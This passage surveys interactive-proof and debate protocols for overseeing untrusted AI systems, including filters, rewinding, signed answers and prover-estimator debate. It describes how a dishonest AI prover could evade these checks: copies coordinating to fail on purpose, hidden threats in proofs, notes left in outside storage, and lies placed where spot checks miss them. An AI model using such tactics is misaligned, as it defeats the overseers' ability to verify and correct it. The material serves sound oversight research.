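The theorems assume that the verifier is a fixed program that uses a message only for the checks it specifies, but a person who reads a proof may react to anything in it. Christiano points out that a valid proof of a theorem could contain a threat, or an argument that tricks its readers into giving the prover more influence. A scientific model supplied as a program could make accurate predictions and also do something destructive when someone runs it. Both would pass every test of correctness. This problem is separate from how often people misjudge the proof itself.

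Several proposals for AI advisers therefore restrict what reaches the person. Stuart Armstrong has suggested a "low-bandwidth oracle", an AI system that only answers questions and must pick each answer from a short list. With eight possible answers, the system controls three bits, and its users can work out in advance what they would do in response to each one. But the answer comes without a proof, so the design relies on rewarding the system for accuracy.

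Christiano's scheme relies on proofs for yes answers. The AI system can communicate only through a filter, a program that checks whether the system's message solves the problem and reports yes or no. The users build a full solution bit by bit, like the robust machine for Ko's theorem, asking a new copy of the system at each step whether any valid schedule has the beginning they are testing. The filter reports yes only if the copy has given it a valid schedule with that beginning. The users reward a copy that finds one and destroy a copy that doesn't.

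Each reply carries at most one bit, but the copies together could still choose the whole schedule if they all prefer the same one. Each copy would find a schedule only when the beginning it is asked about matches the start of the one they prefer, and would otherwise fail on purpose. The users would end up with that schedule, and the copies would have recovered all 20 bits. The filter can't prevent this because it can check only the "yes" replies.

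Christiano answered that no copy would fail on purpose, because each would care more about its own survival than about anything the others could achieve later. Commenters replied that the copies might coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what the others would do, or that a copy might expect a later, escaped system to compensate it for its punishment. Christiano eventually agreed and added a note to the essay saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

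*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replaces Christiano's threats with proofs. The AI system must prove its negative answers too, in an interactive proof with a program that passes on only the result. The users can then extract the shortest valid solution, with ties broken by dictionary order, so the system cannot choose which solution they get. It can still refuse to cooperate. The proposal also leaves open how much extra work the proofs would require, and with known protocols that amount is a serious obstacle.

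A commenter objected that one bit would be little use, because knowing that a design exists doesn't tell anyone how to build it. The bit-by-bit search answers this objection, but it also shows that the number of bits that reach the user is a poor measure of the danger. The prover has almost no control over a thousand-bit schedule if the verifier would have accepted no other, but it has 20 bits of control if it can choose freely among 20-bit messages.

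A hint of b bits can cut the running time by at most a factor of 2^b, so a prover limited to a few bits can't help much with a hard problem. This limit applies to what the prover sends to the checking program, not to what the program passes on to its user. In the sum-check proof for the formula with 60 variables, the prover sends about 49,000 bits. The program reads them all and reports only that the formula is unsatisfiable or that the proof failed.

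A solution can be harmful even if the prover had no influence over it. Removing the prover's choice gives the users something like a typical solution to the problem as they wrote it down. In Christiano's example of a search for a cancer cure, almost all the substances that meet the stated conditions might also be deadly to everyone. Christiano's earlier essay *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers have an automatic test for whether an AI system is friendly to humans. With such a test, they could safely ask even a hostile system to design a friendly one. No such test exists, and for most questions about what people want, nobody can write down the conditions a filter would have to check.

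## Judgement that can be asked but not inspected

Nobody can write down the exact conditions that make a legal contract acceptable, but an experienced lawyer can read a clause and decide whether it is acceptable. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which a verifier can query but not replace with a formula.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, a company trains a language model to draft contracts, and each draft needs a verdict to use in training. Paying a lawyer to read a long contract for a single verdict would be far too expensive, so the verifier must reach the verdict with very few questions. The same setup covers large databases such as the web, which a verifier can search but not read in full.

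In the formal version, the computation is a circuit with oracle gates as well as the usual AND, OR and NOT gates. Each oracle gate sends a question to the judge and passes on the answer. The prover claims that the circuit produces a certain output, and the verifier wants to check this with far fewer questions than running the circuit would take. An oracle is a fixed function, so the same question always gets the same answer. People are less consistent, and a dishonest prover can sometimes exploit the inconsistency.

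### Where the sum-check protocol fails

The proof that IP = PSPACE relies on the sum-check protocol, whose last step fails when the formula contains questions to a judge. In that step, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random numbers such as 5, 10 and 3. Suppose the formula includes the judge's verdict on clause x of a contract with 1,024 clauses, where x has ten bits. The verifier would then need the verdict on a clause whose first bit is 5 and second bit is 10, but no such clause exists for the judge to read.

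It is possible to define a value for such points. If O(0) and O(1) are the verdicts on two clauses, written as 0 or 1, the polynomial

(1 − r)·O(0) + r·O(1)

agrees with the judge at r = 0 and r = 1, and at r = 5 it equals 5·O(1) − 4·O(0). With ten bits, the corresponding polynomial is a weighted sum of all 1,024 verdicts, and at a random point in a large field almost certainly none of the weights is zero. A prover that knows all the verdicts can compute this sum, but the verifier can't check it without asking about every clause.

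A cleverer protocol would not save the theorem that IP = PSPACE, which fails with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, a function whose answers come from independent coin tosses. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024; "ROM" stands for "random oracle model") cites a 1994 proof of this by Richard Chang and colleagues. Theorems about written witnesses still hold when every party can query an oracle, but checking a witness may take as many questions to the judge as the original computation.

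In 2025, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, concluded from this that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, a rule that Chen and colleagues quote. The team presents the rule as a heuristic with exceptions. It applies when the verifier is a person or something equally hard to formalize. If the verifier is a program with known workings, methods that don't relativize can still be used. Somebody might also find a way to use these methods with human judges, which the team would welcome because these methods are often more powerful.

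Relativizing is also not enough by itself. An oracle that every party can consult represents the limits of human intuition, but not what an AI system recognizes and cannot explain. A random oracle is also a harder case than a human judge, whose answers follow patterns. Theorems about random oracles rule out protocols that work for every possible judge, so a protocol for human judges has to assume something more.

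### When every answer matters

Barbara and colleagues prove that a verifier sometimes can't reduce the number of questions it asks by more than a constant factor. Their hard problem is a parity. For example, 1,000 yes-or-no questions have random answers, and a prover claims that the number of yes answers is even. Changing any single answer would make a true claim false.

Suppose the verifier always accepts an honest prover and asks the judge only 100 of the 1,000 questions. A dishonest prover can pick one question at random and run the honest prover's program as if that question had the opposite answer. Because the answers are random, a list with one changed answer looks like any other list, so the prover's messages don't reveal which question it picked. The verifier asks that question with probability at most 1/10, so it accepts a false claim with probability at least 9/10. To reduce that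 probability to 1/3, the verifier has to ask at least 667 questions.

The general theorem is that for every time bound t, some computation of about t steps requires the verifier to ask a number of questions proportional to t. Longer messages, more rounds and more running time for the verifier do not help. Cryptography doesn't help either, because the dishonest prover does little more work than the honest one, so a limit on computing power that stopped the dishonest prover would stop the honest one too.

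A second theorem shows that some claims require long messages. One such claim is that there is a string of t bits for which the judge answers "no" to each of t questions. The prover has to send a number of bits proportional to t, even if the verifier may ask the judge a polynomial number of questions, so the proof can't be much shorter than the string itself. For claims that don't involve an oracle, Kilian's hash protocol works with messages far shorter than the witness.

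### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. A parity is not robust at all, because a single wrong answer changes it.

To support a false output from a robust computation, a prover has to lie often. If the computation uses the judge's answers to a million questions and is 1%-robust, more than 10,000 of the prover's claimed answers must be wrong for the output to be false. Checking one at random misses the wrong answers with probability below 0.99, and 110 random checks all miss with probability below 0.99^110, or about 0.331. So asking the judge 110 questions exposes the prover with probability greater than 2/3. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes 1,375 questions. Neither number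 depends on how many answers the computation uses.

Writing out the answers also removes the obstacle to ordinary proof systems. The claim that a given list of answers leads to a given output doesn't involve the judge, so the prover can prove it by standard methods. The verifier then only has to find out whether the list is mostly true. This requires a commitment to the list, which one of Chen and colleagues' protocols makes with a hash function:

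1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the hash of the record.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the recorded answers lead to the recorded questions and the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 for ε = 1%, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the judge and accepts if all the answers match.

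The 200 checks miss a false record with probability below 14%. The protocol needs a constant number of rounds, but it is sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against every prover. These use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the claim. But the verifier's running time still grows with ε times the number of questions, multiplied by the depth of the circuit. For a million questions and ε = 1%, ε times the number of questions is 10,000, before multiplying by the depth. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums that commit it to its answers at each stage, and the verifier needs more checks as the number of stages grows.

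### Oracles that are polynomials

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues places no restriction on the computation. Instead, it requires the oracle to be a polynomial O of low degree d that anyone can evaluate at every point of a large field. Guan and colleagues credit Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson with showing in 2009 that IP = PSPACE survives if the proof system has this kind of access. With a cryptographic commitment, a single question from the verifier is enough, even if the computation asks a million:

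1. The prover finds a polynomial G that passes through all the questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It also computes the polynomial F(z) = O(G(z)), whose values at 1, 2 and so on are the answers. It commits to both polynomials.
2. It proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier draws a random point u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u), with a proof that they match its commitments.
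4. The verifier asks the oracle for its value at G(u) and accepts if the reply is F(u).

If even one recorded answer is false, F(z) and O(G(z)) are different polynomials. Each has degree at most a million times d, so they agree at no more than that many points. For d = 100 and a field with 2^128 elements, a check at a random u misses the error with probability below 10^-30. This protocol can therefore handle a parity, where changing any one answer changes the result.

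But G(u) is almost always a meaningless question that a lawyer could not answer. A database is more suitable because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a low-degree polynomial. However, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it from the whole database. The commitment also relies on a lattice problem being hard, so a sufficiently powerful prover could break it.

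### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues fix the prover's answers in advance without cryptography. They assume the prover is an AI model running on a machine the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state after the model computes its record, then restores that state before each question about the record.

Each reply then depends only on the saved state and the question. The state therefore fixes the reply to every possible question, as a written proof would, even though nobody writes the replies out. A cheating model can do no better than a prover that sends a written proof, and the verifier avoids the loss in soundness that comes with using a second prover.

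The main theorem covers ε-robust circuits with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, provided that each question to the judge is short. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it guarantees the following:

- The verifier reads the circuit once, in time about S, and can reuse what it has computed for every later input.
- For each input, the verifier needs time about n + m + 1/ε and a number of questions proportional to 1/ε.
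- The honest prover needs time about n + m + S + 1/ε, so proving takes little longer than running the computation.
- No rewindable prover, however powerful, gets a false output accepted with probability above 1/3.

For ε = 1%, the verifier makes 180 checks, which miss a false record with probability at most 1/6. Encoding the record and reading single entries from it can each fail with probability at most 1/12, so the total error probability is at most 1/3. Running the protocol 26 times, restarting it each time, reduces the error below 2^-40.

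Guan and colleagues tested an implementation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small image classifier that receives only six bright pixels of a digit and is right for 59.4% of random pixel selections. The circuit queries this classifier on many selections from the same image and accepts a digit if it is the output for more than half of them. The largest circuits made 2^26 (about 67 million) queries. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to achieve a soundness error below 2^-40, whatever the size of the circuit.

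At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as evaluating the circuit directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. These comparisons used a table of precomputed replies, so each question took almost no time to answer. If each judgement took a long time, the verifier would start to save time on much smaller circuits.

Guan and colleagues chose 50 favourable test images, on which the circuit was clearly robust. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, so the correct digit typically won about 81% of the votes. They also point out that a verifier doesn't need a prover for a simple majority, since it could estimate the result by asking about a similar number of random selections itself. The protocol is useful when the circuit processes the replies further or uses them to choose later questions. Their circuits did neither, so the experiment measures the protocol's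 overhead on a problem that didn't require it.

Rewinding can also be faster than hashing. On an ordinary computation without a judge, the rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover of Flock, a recent hash-based system. Part of the speedup comes from a lower security level, which is possible because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees it, while a prover in Flock can retry in private until it gets favorable challenges. In the theory, saving and restoring a state takes no time, but for a large model each restoration requires copying a lot of data.

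Soundness fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. A model that can write to a file, a shared cache or a website could leave a note about an earlier question and use it in later answers. The saved state must also include the model's source of random numbers. Restoring the full state is much easier for a model without tools, as is isolating two copies. If an agent browses the web or calls outside services during the proof, the verifier would have to rewind those services too.

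### Signed answers

A judge can make each answer checkable by signing it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) assumes that the oracle returns a digital signature on every pair of question and answer. Anyone with the public key can confirm the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. Chiesa and Tromer introduced this idea for random oracles in 2010.

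The prover collects the signed answers and proves that it has a complete record of the computation, that the record leads to the claimed output, and that every signature in it is valid. Checking such a record doesn't require any questions to the judge, so the verifier only has to read a short proof along the lines of Kilian's protocol. The computation need not be robust, because even a single false answer would require a forged signature.

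The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. The signer could be tamper-resistant hardware for a database or program, the laboratory for a laboratory test, or the physician for a medical assessment.

The theorem treats the judge as a fixed function, but human judges are inconsistent, and a prover can exploit this. If a physician answers a certain question wrongly one time in twenty, and the mistakes are independent, a prover that asks it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. It could then use that signed answer and discard the others. To prevent this, the signer has to keep a record of past questions and answers, and repeat the first answer whenever a question is asked again.

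### Proofs that hide the evidence

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in confidential evidence. A drug company may want to show a partner that its new molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing the molecule's structure. An employee may want to prove fitness for work without handing over medical records. Zero-knowledge proofs allow this for ordinary computations, which suggests they might also allow it when the computation consults a judge.

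There is no general way to do it without signatures. The proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and 0 means the molecule passed. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. The prover's secret is the label of that row, and looking up an entry in any row requires knowing that row's label.

For m = 20, the table has 1,048,576 rows. With probability about 37%, no row is all zeros and the claim is false. A dishonest prover can then choose a row at random and run the honest prover's program as if that row were all zeros. The verifier receives exactly the messages it would receive if the row really were all zeros. To reject in one case and accept in the other, it must look at an entry in that row, so it must know the row's label. An honest verifier that reliably checks a true claim therefore learns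 the secret.

The theorem holds even if the verifier may run much longer than the original computation. It also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but can't recover a complete witness. Adding a second prover that argues against the first doesn't help, because the second prover and the verifier can together act as a single verifier.

Similar molecules often behave alike, unlike random rows, so a particular laboratory test might still allow a private proof. But no method can work for all tests if it treats them purely as oracles. Signed answers remove this difficulty because the verifier can confirm a result without submitting the molecule, though the laboratory still sees it. The signed protocol is zero-knowledge and assumes only that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

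### Where the honest prover gets its answers

The verifier asks few questions in these protocols, but the honest prover needs the answers to all of them. For a computation that asks a million questions and is 1%-robust, the requirements are:

| Method | Verifier's questions | Prover's questions | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | 200 | 1 million | Robust computation, unbroken hash function |
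| Rewinding | 180 | 1 million | Robust computation, no outside storage |
| Oracle of degree d | 1 | Up to d million | Answers at every field point, unbroken commitment |
| Signed answers | 0 | 1 million | Honest signer, no forgeries |

This is no obstacle if the judge is a database or an image classifier, but nobody can collect a million verdicts from a person for each computation, so a practical prover would have to predict most of them. An AI model trained on human verdicts could do this, but it would sometimes be wrong. If it mispredicts 1% of the answers, 200 checks find at least one mismatch with probability 87%, and the verifier then rejects a prover that answered as accurately as it could.

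A verifier can tolerate such errors if the computation is robust enough. Suppose it is 5%-robust and an honest prover mispredicts at most 1% of the answers. The verifier makes 500 random checks and accepts the output if it finds at most 12 mismatches. An honest prover produces at most 5 mismatches on average, while a prover that supports a false output produces more than 25. The verifier therefore has less than a 0.5% chance of rejecting an honest prover, and less than a 0.5% chance of accepting a false output. The honest prover's errors are too few to change the output.

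The signed protocol saves work for the verifier but not for the judge. Predictions can't replace signed answers, so someone still has to give and sign a million verdicts.

### Which judgements are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so an outcome that depends on a few answers doesn't mean much. They suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

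This works well for one question that goes to many people, as long as the vote isn't close. If 70 out of 100 people say yes, changing 19 answers still leaves a majority. But if 499,900 out of a million people would say yes, a prover has to change only 101 answers to report a majority falsely. A verifier that wrongly assumes 1% robustness, and so makes only 110 random checks, has about a 1% chance of finding one of the changed answers.

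The verifier can enforce a margin instead of assuming one, by accepting only if at least 51% of the recorded answers are yes. If no more than half of the people would really say yes, at least 1% of the recorded answers must be false, and 110 checks expose the prover with probability greater than 2/3. However, this method leaves close votes undecided.

A contract is much harder to check if one bad clause can ruin it. If one of a contract's 1,000 clauses lets the other side cancel every payment, a prover that calls the contract safe has to lie about only that clause. Checking 110 different clauses at random finds it with probability 11%, and raising the probability to 2/3 takes 667 checks, as it does for the parity.

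Asking more lawyers about each clause protects against honest mistakes, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on the fatal clause. If 101 lawyers judge every clause, the record contains 101,000 verdicts. The prover has to falsify only 51 of them, about 0.05% of the record, to reverse the majority on that clause. The verifier would need roughly 2,200 random checks to find a false verdict with probability 2/3. Asking one lawyer about each clause would take only 1,000 questions and no prover.

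An early question can be just as decisive. Suppose the computation's first question is whether the contract falls under consumer law, and the answer determines the other 999 questions. A prover can lie about the first answer and answer the rest truthfully. The definition of robustness counts only answers that are wrong for the question actually asked, so only one answer in a thousand is wrong, but it may reverse the outcome. If there are only a few such questions and the verifier knows which they are, it can ask the judge those questions directly.

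The verifier can't ask the lawyer about only a few clauses when any of the 1,000 might be the fatal one. Signed answers from the lawyer would work, but the lawyer would first have to judge every clause. If a second prover had an interest in exposing the first, it could name the bad clause, and the verifier would then need to ask the lawyer only about that one.

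## Two provers who compete

Suppose one prover, Alice, claims that every clause of the contract is acceptable, and a second prover, Bob, gets a reward for naming one that isn't. The lawyer, who is the verifier, reads only the clause Bob names. If that clause is acceptable, or if Bob names none, the lawyer accepts Alice's claim.

Asking only one question gives the verifier a weaker kind of soundness than with a single prover. The verifier accepts a claim because Bob failed to refute it, and his failure is evidence for the claim only if he can find a bad clause and wants to win.

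### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on contests of this kind. In this zero-sum game, two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. If both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way, compared with NP when the judge checks an answer directly.

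The proof is short because a quantified formula already describes a game. One example is the statement that for every bit x there is a bit y different from x. Bob disputes it, so he chooses x. Alice then chooses y, and the judge checks whether they differ. Alice wins by choosing 1 − x. If the statement is instead that some bit y differs from every bit x, Alice has to choose first, and Bob wins by copying her.

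In general, Alice chooses the "there is" variables and Bob the "for every" variables, in the order they appear. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false. Every problem in PSPACE translates into such a formula, so debate covers all of PSPACE. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can go through all the debates one at a time and work out who wins with best play. Hence DEBATE = PSPACE.

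The judge evaluates the formula only at 0 and 1, so the formula can include questions to an oracle, such as a lawyer or a laboratory, and each question is well defined. The theorem therefore relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE.

Debates can also be much shorter than interactive proofs. Bob can dispute the claim that a 60-variable formula is unsatisfiable by sending a satisfying assignment, which takes 60 bits. The sum-check prover needs about 49,000 bits to prove the same claim.

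An opponent can take away choices that soundness leaves to a single prover. Suppose Alice sends the hospital a schedule and claims it is the first valid one in dictionary order. Bob can refute this by sending an earlier valid schedule, so Alice loses her 20 bits of choice and nobody has to prove that no earlier schedule exists. If Alice mentions only supplier A's failed safety tests, Bob can add supplier B's. Both remedies again depend on Bob to supply what Alice left out.

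*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three gate values, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 43 bits for a trillion gates. The paper's figure of about 20 queries for a question of a million bits is the minimum for any problem in which every bit can matter. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

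### Referees for hire

Theorists studied competing provers long before anyone proposed them for AI systems. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian designed a protocol in which a referee questions each of two competing provers in private. It decides PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than any known single-prover protocol, but the algebraic methods it uses don't relativize.

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied the idea to rented computers. A client pays two servers to run the same program and assumes that at least one of them is honest. If they report different results after a million steps, the client finds out who is wrong as follows:

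1. It asks both servers for a hash of the machine's entire state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the servers part ways later, and otherwise earlier. The client asks about the middle of the remaining range.
3. After 20 rounds, it has found a single step before which the servers agree and after which they don't.
4. The servers reveal the few memory cells that this step uses, and the client carries out the step itself.

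Unless the other server has found a collision in the hash function, the state before the disputed step must be correct, because the honest server vouches for it. The client receives 40 hashes in all, or 1,280 bytes with a 256-bit hash. The honest server only has to run the program and answer truthfully, without searching for a flaw in the other's work.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, 2025) extends this to data. A learner has to choose the better of two models and can consult two provers, one of them honest. The learner needs only one query to the ground truth to choose a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With a single prover, it would have to query the ground truth at almost every point.

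A verifier can need only one query if it repeatedly halves the question the provers disagree about. Suppose they disagree about how many of a million scans a model misclassifies. Each prover states the number of errors in each half of the scans, so they must disagree about at least one half. The verifier then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings the provers disagree about a single scan, and one biopsy shows which of them is right. However, the honest prover has to know the right label for every scan.

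### One honest oracle

In *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, Hirahara (2015) studies which problems a verifier can solve if it has two oracles and knows only that one of them is always right, and calls a polynomial-time procedure for this task a selector. If the oracles agree, the selector outputs their answer, so it needs to compute further only when they disagree.

Suppose the two oracles disagree about whether a quantified formula with 60 variables is true. The verifier sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, and asks both oracles about the two shorter formulas. If an oracle's new answers contradict its old one, the verifier believes the other oracle. If neither contradicts itself, they must disagree about one of the shorter formulas, and the verifier repeats the process with that one. After 60 rounds and at most 240 questions, no variables remain and the verifier can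 evaluate the formula itself.

Hirahara shows that selectors without coin tosses exist for the hardest problems in PSPACE and for no problem outside PSPACE. With coin tosses, they also exist for the hardest problems in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle. A verifier with only one untrusted oracle for such a problem can't check its answers unless EXP^NP equals NEXP. So a guarantee that one of two oracles is honest helps, even without specifying which.

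A selector can also handle many oracles when only one is honest. It repeatedly sets an oracle that answers yes against one that answers no and drops the loser. With 100 oracles, this takes at most 99 contests.

### What stronger variants reach

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers. Suppose Alice claims that a network of 2^100 points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. She can't write the colouring down, but if her claim is false, Bob can question copies of her until he finds a link whose ends have the same colour. The verifier then asks a different copy about each end. The copies can't adapt their answers to each other, so Alice has to keep to a single colouring.

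This lets debate reach NEXP, the same class that two cooperating provers reach when they cannot communicate with each other. Because Bob finds the error, the proof needs no algebraic encoding and the result relativizes, but Bob may have to search 2^100 points to find it.

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, sorts proposals for supervising AI systems by the problems they can handle. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, a polynomial-time human has a strategy that makes an optimal model answer correctly. The catalogue also covers these methods:

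- In amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who can ask the model about subquestions.
- In recursive reward modelling, models help the human to judge other models.
- In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

Some versions allow pointers, short references to stored text of any length. R is the class of all problems that some program can decide.

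| Proposal | Class | Assumption besides optimal models |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a human | P | None |
| Debate | PSPACE | Opponents with opposite aims |
| Amplification | PSPACE | Correct answers to all subquestions |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | Reward models that match human verdicts |
| Market making | EXP | No argument left that changes the prediction |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Copies that can't see each other's answers |
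| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | Stored text of unlimited length |

The classes are lower limits, and Hubinger has since marked the list as out of date. A follow-up raises amplification without pointers to EXP.

A commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model will play optimally, and arguments about optimal play don't show that real models are safe. Another replied that complexity classes are an analogy for what people can and can't check, and that it is still useful to know what a training method would produce at its optimum. But the analogy doesn't show how hard it is for an honest debater to win, and real debates will favour the liar if arguing honestly takes exponential time and lying doesn't.

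### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore limit the honest side, as doubly-efficient proofs do. An honest prover must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation that takes T steps, uses memory S and asks a human judge questions of length l, they prove two bounds:

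| | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| With cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

Without cross-examination, Alice states what the machine's memory contains halfway through the computation, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. With cross-examination, Alice writes out the entire computation and Bob points to a wrong step.

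The computation doesn't have to be robust, although it does in the protocols that Chen and colleagues designed for a single prover and an arbitrary judge. If Alice gives the wrong parity for a million verdicts, Bob can point to the false verdict, and the verifier asks the judge about that one.

Human judges are inconsistent, so another theorem lets Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, raters judge that study and the verifier compares their verdicts with her estimate.

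Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if no verdict's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The verifier then needs on the order of K² verdicts, however long the computation is. Even for K = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability.

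Two requirements limit what doubly-efficient debate can do. The provers have to predict human verdicts accurately, as a single prover would. Alice also has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Under the same requirement, a programmer would have to justify every line of a large program before anyone questioned any of them.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

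Recursive debate avoids this work. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and she splits only that one further. But Bob now has to know where the error is.

Suppose Alice claims that a 250-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 125-digit primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows one of these claims is false, but he can't factor the number and has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten. Reaching a single number takes about 125 rounds, and his chance of guessing right every time is about 10^-125.

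Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. The verifier can't solve it by distrusting Alice, because a debate about a real prime would look the same. Here Bob could prove that the number is composite with a base from the Miller–Rabin test, but many false arguments have no such shortcut.

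Language models can also detect flaws they fail to point out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write summaries, judge whether a summary was flawed, and describe the flaw. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the researchers saw no clear sign that larger models had a smaller gap between detecting a flaw and describing it. The experiment shows that such a gap can exist, but not how large it is in today's far more capable models.

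### Probabilities instead of a search

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a human can judge what is left.

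Alice receives a reward proportional to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and a penalty if she doesn't. Between rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts.

In the false prime example, Bob can state that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. The number then has no chance of being prime, and each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range blindly and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. She gains on average only if she can locate the factor better than Bob can.

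But suppose the number is prime and a dishonest Bob says the same thing. An honest Alice knows that all ten ranges contain no factors, yet Bob's probability for each is off by only 0.1. When she splits one of them, he spreads the remaining 10% over ten smaller ranges and is off by 0.01. The error shrinks tenfold in every round, so Alice earns almost nothing for telling the truth.

The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

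For d levels with q subclaims each, the corrected theorem states:

- If Alice has a ρ-stable decomposition into subclaims that she can answer, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- For every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can run Alice's program at every gate.

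If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The amount of computation Bob's circuit needs is a bigger obstacle. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, and the most stable arguments rest on many pieces of evidence. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers along the way, so training would have to find him by other means. And since the guarantee is an average over questions, Alice may still get away with false answers to some of them.

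Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same problems that works for every question. Alice commits to an answer for each subclaim. If her argument's sensitivity to errors exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he gets by solving a linear program, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

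Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of her 66 don't, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes her with probability about 26%. If she claims only 50 supporting studies, a single lie could create the majority, and she loses because her argument is too sensitive to one error. With ρ = 4 and three levels of 99 subclaims, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 439 times raises this to 99.9%, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 verdicts.

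Honesty is the best strategy for each side here, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that if human judgement is an oracle, the verifier and an honest Bob together need at least on the order of ρ^d questions to check such a decomposition, so the protocol can't be made much more efficient.

In this protocol Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. He solves a linear program and tosses coins, which the verifier could do itself if there were few enough subclaims. The robust computations that a single prover can support are a special case, with ρ at most 1/ε. A second prover helps only if it can locate the error better than chance.

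### When both provers are wrong

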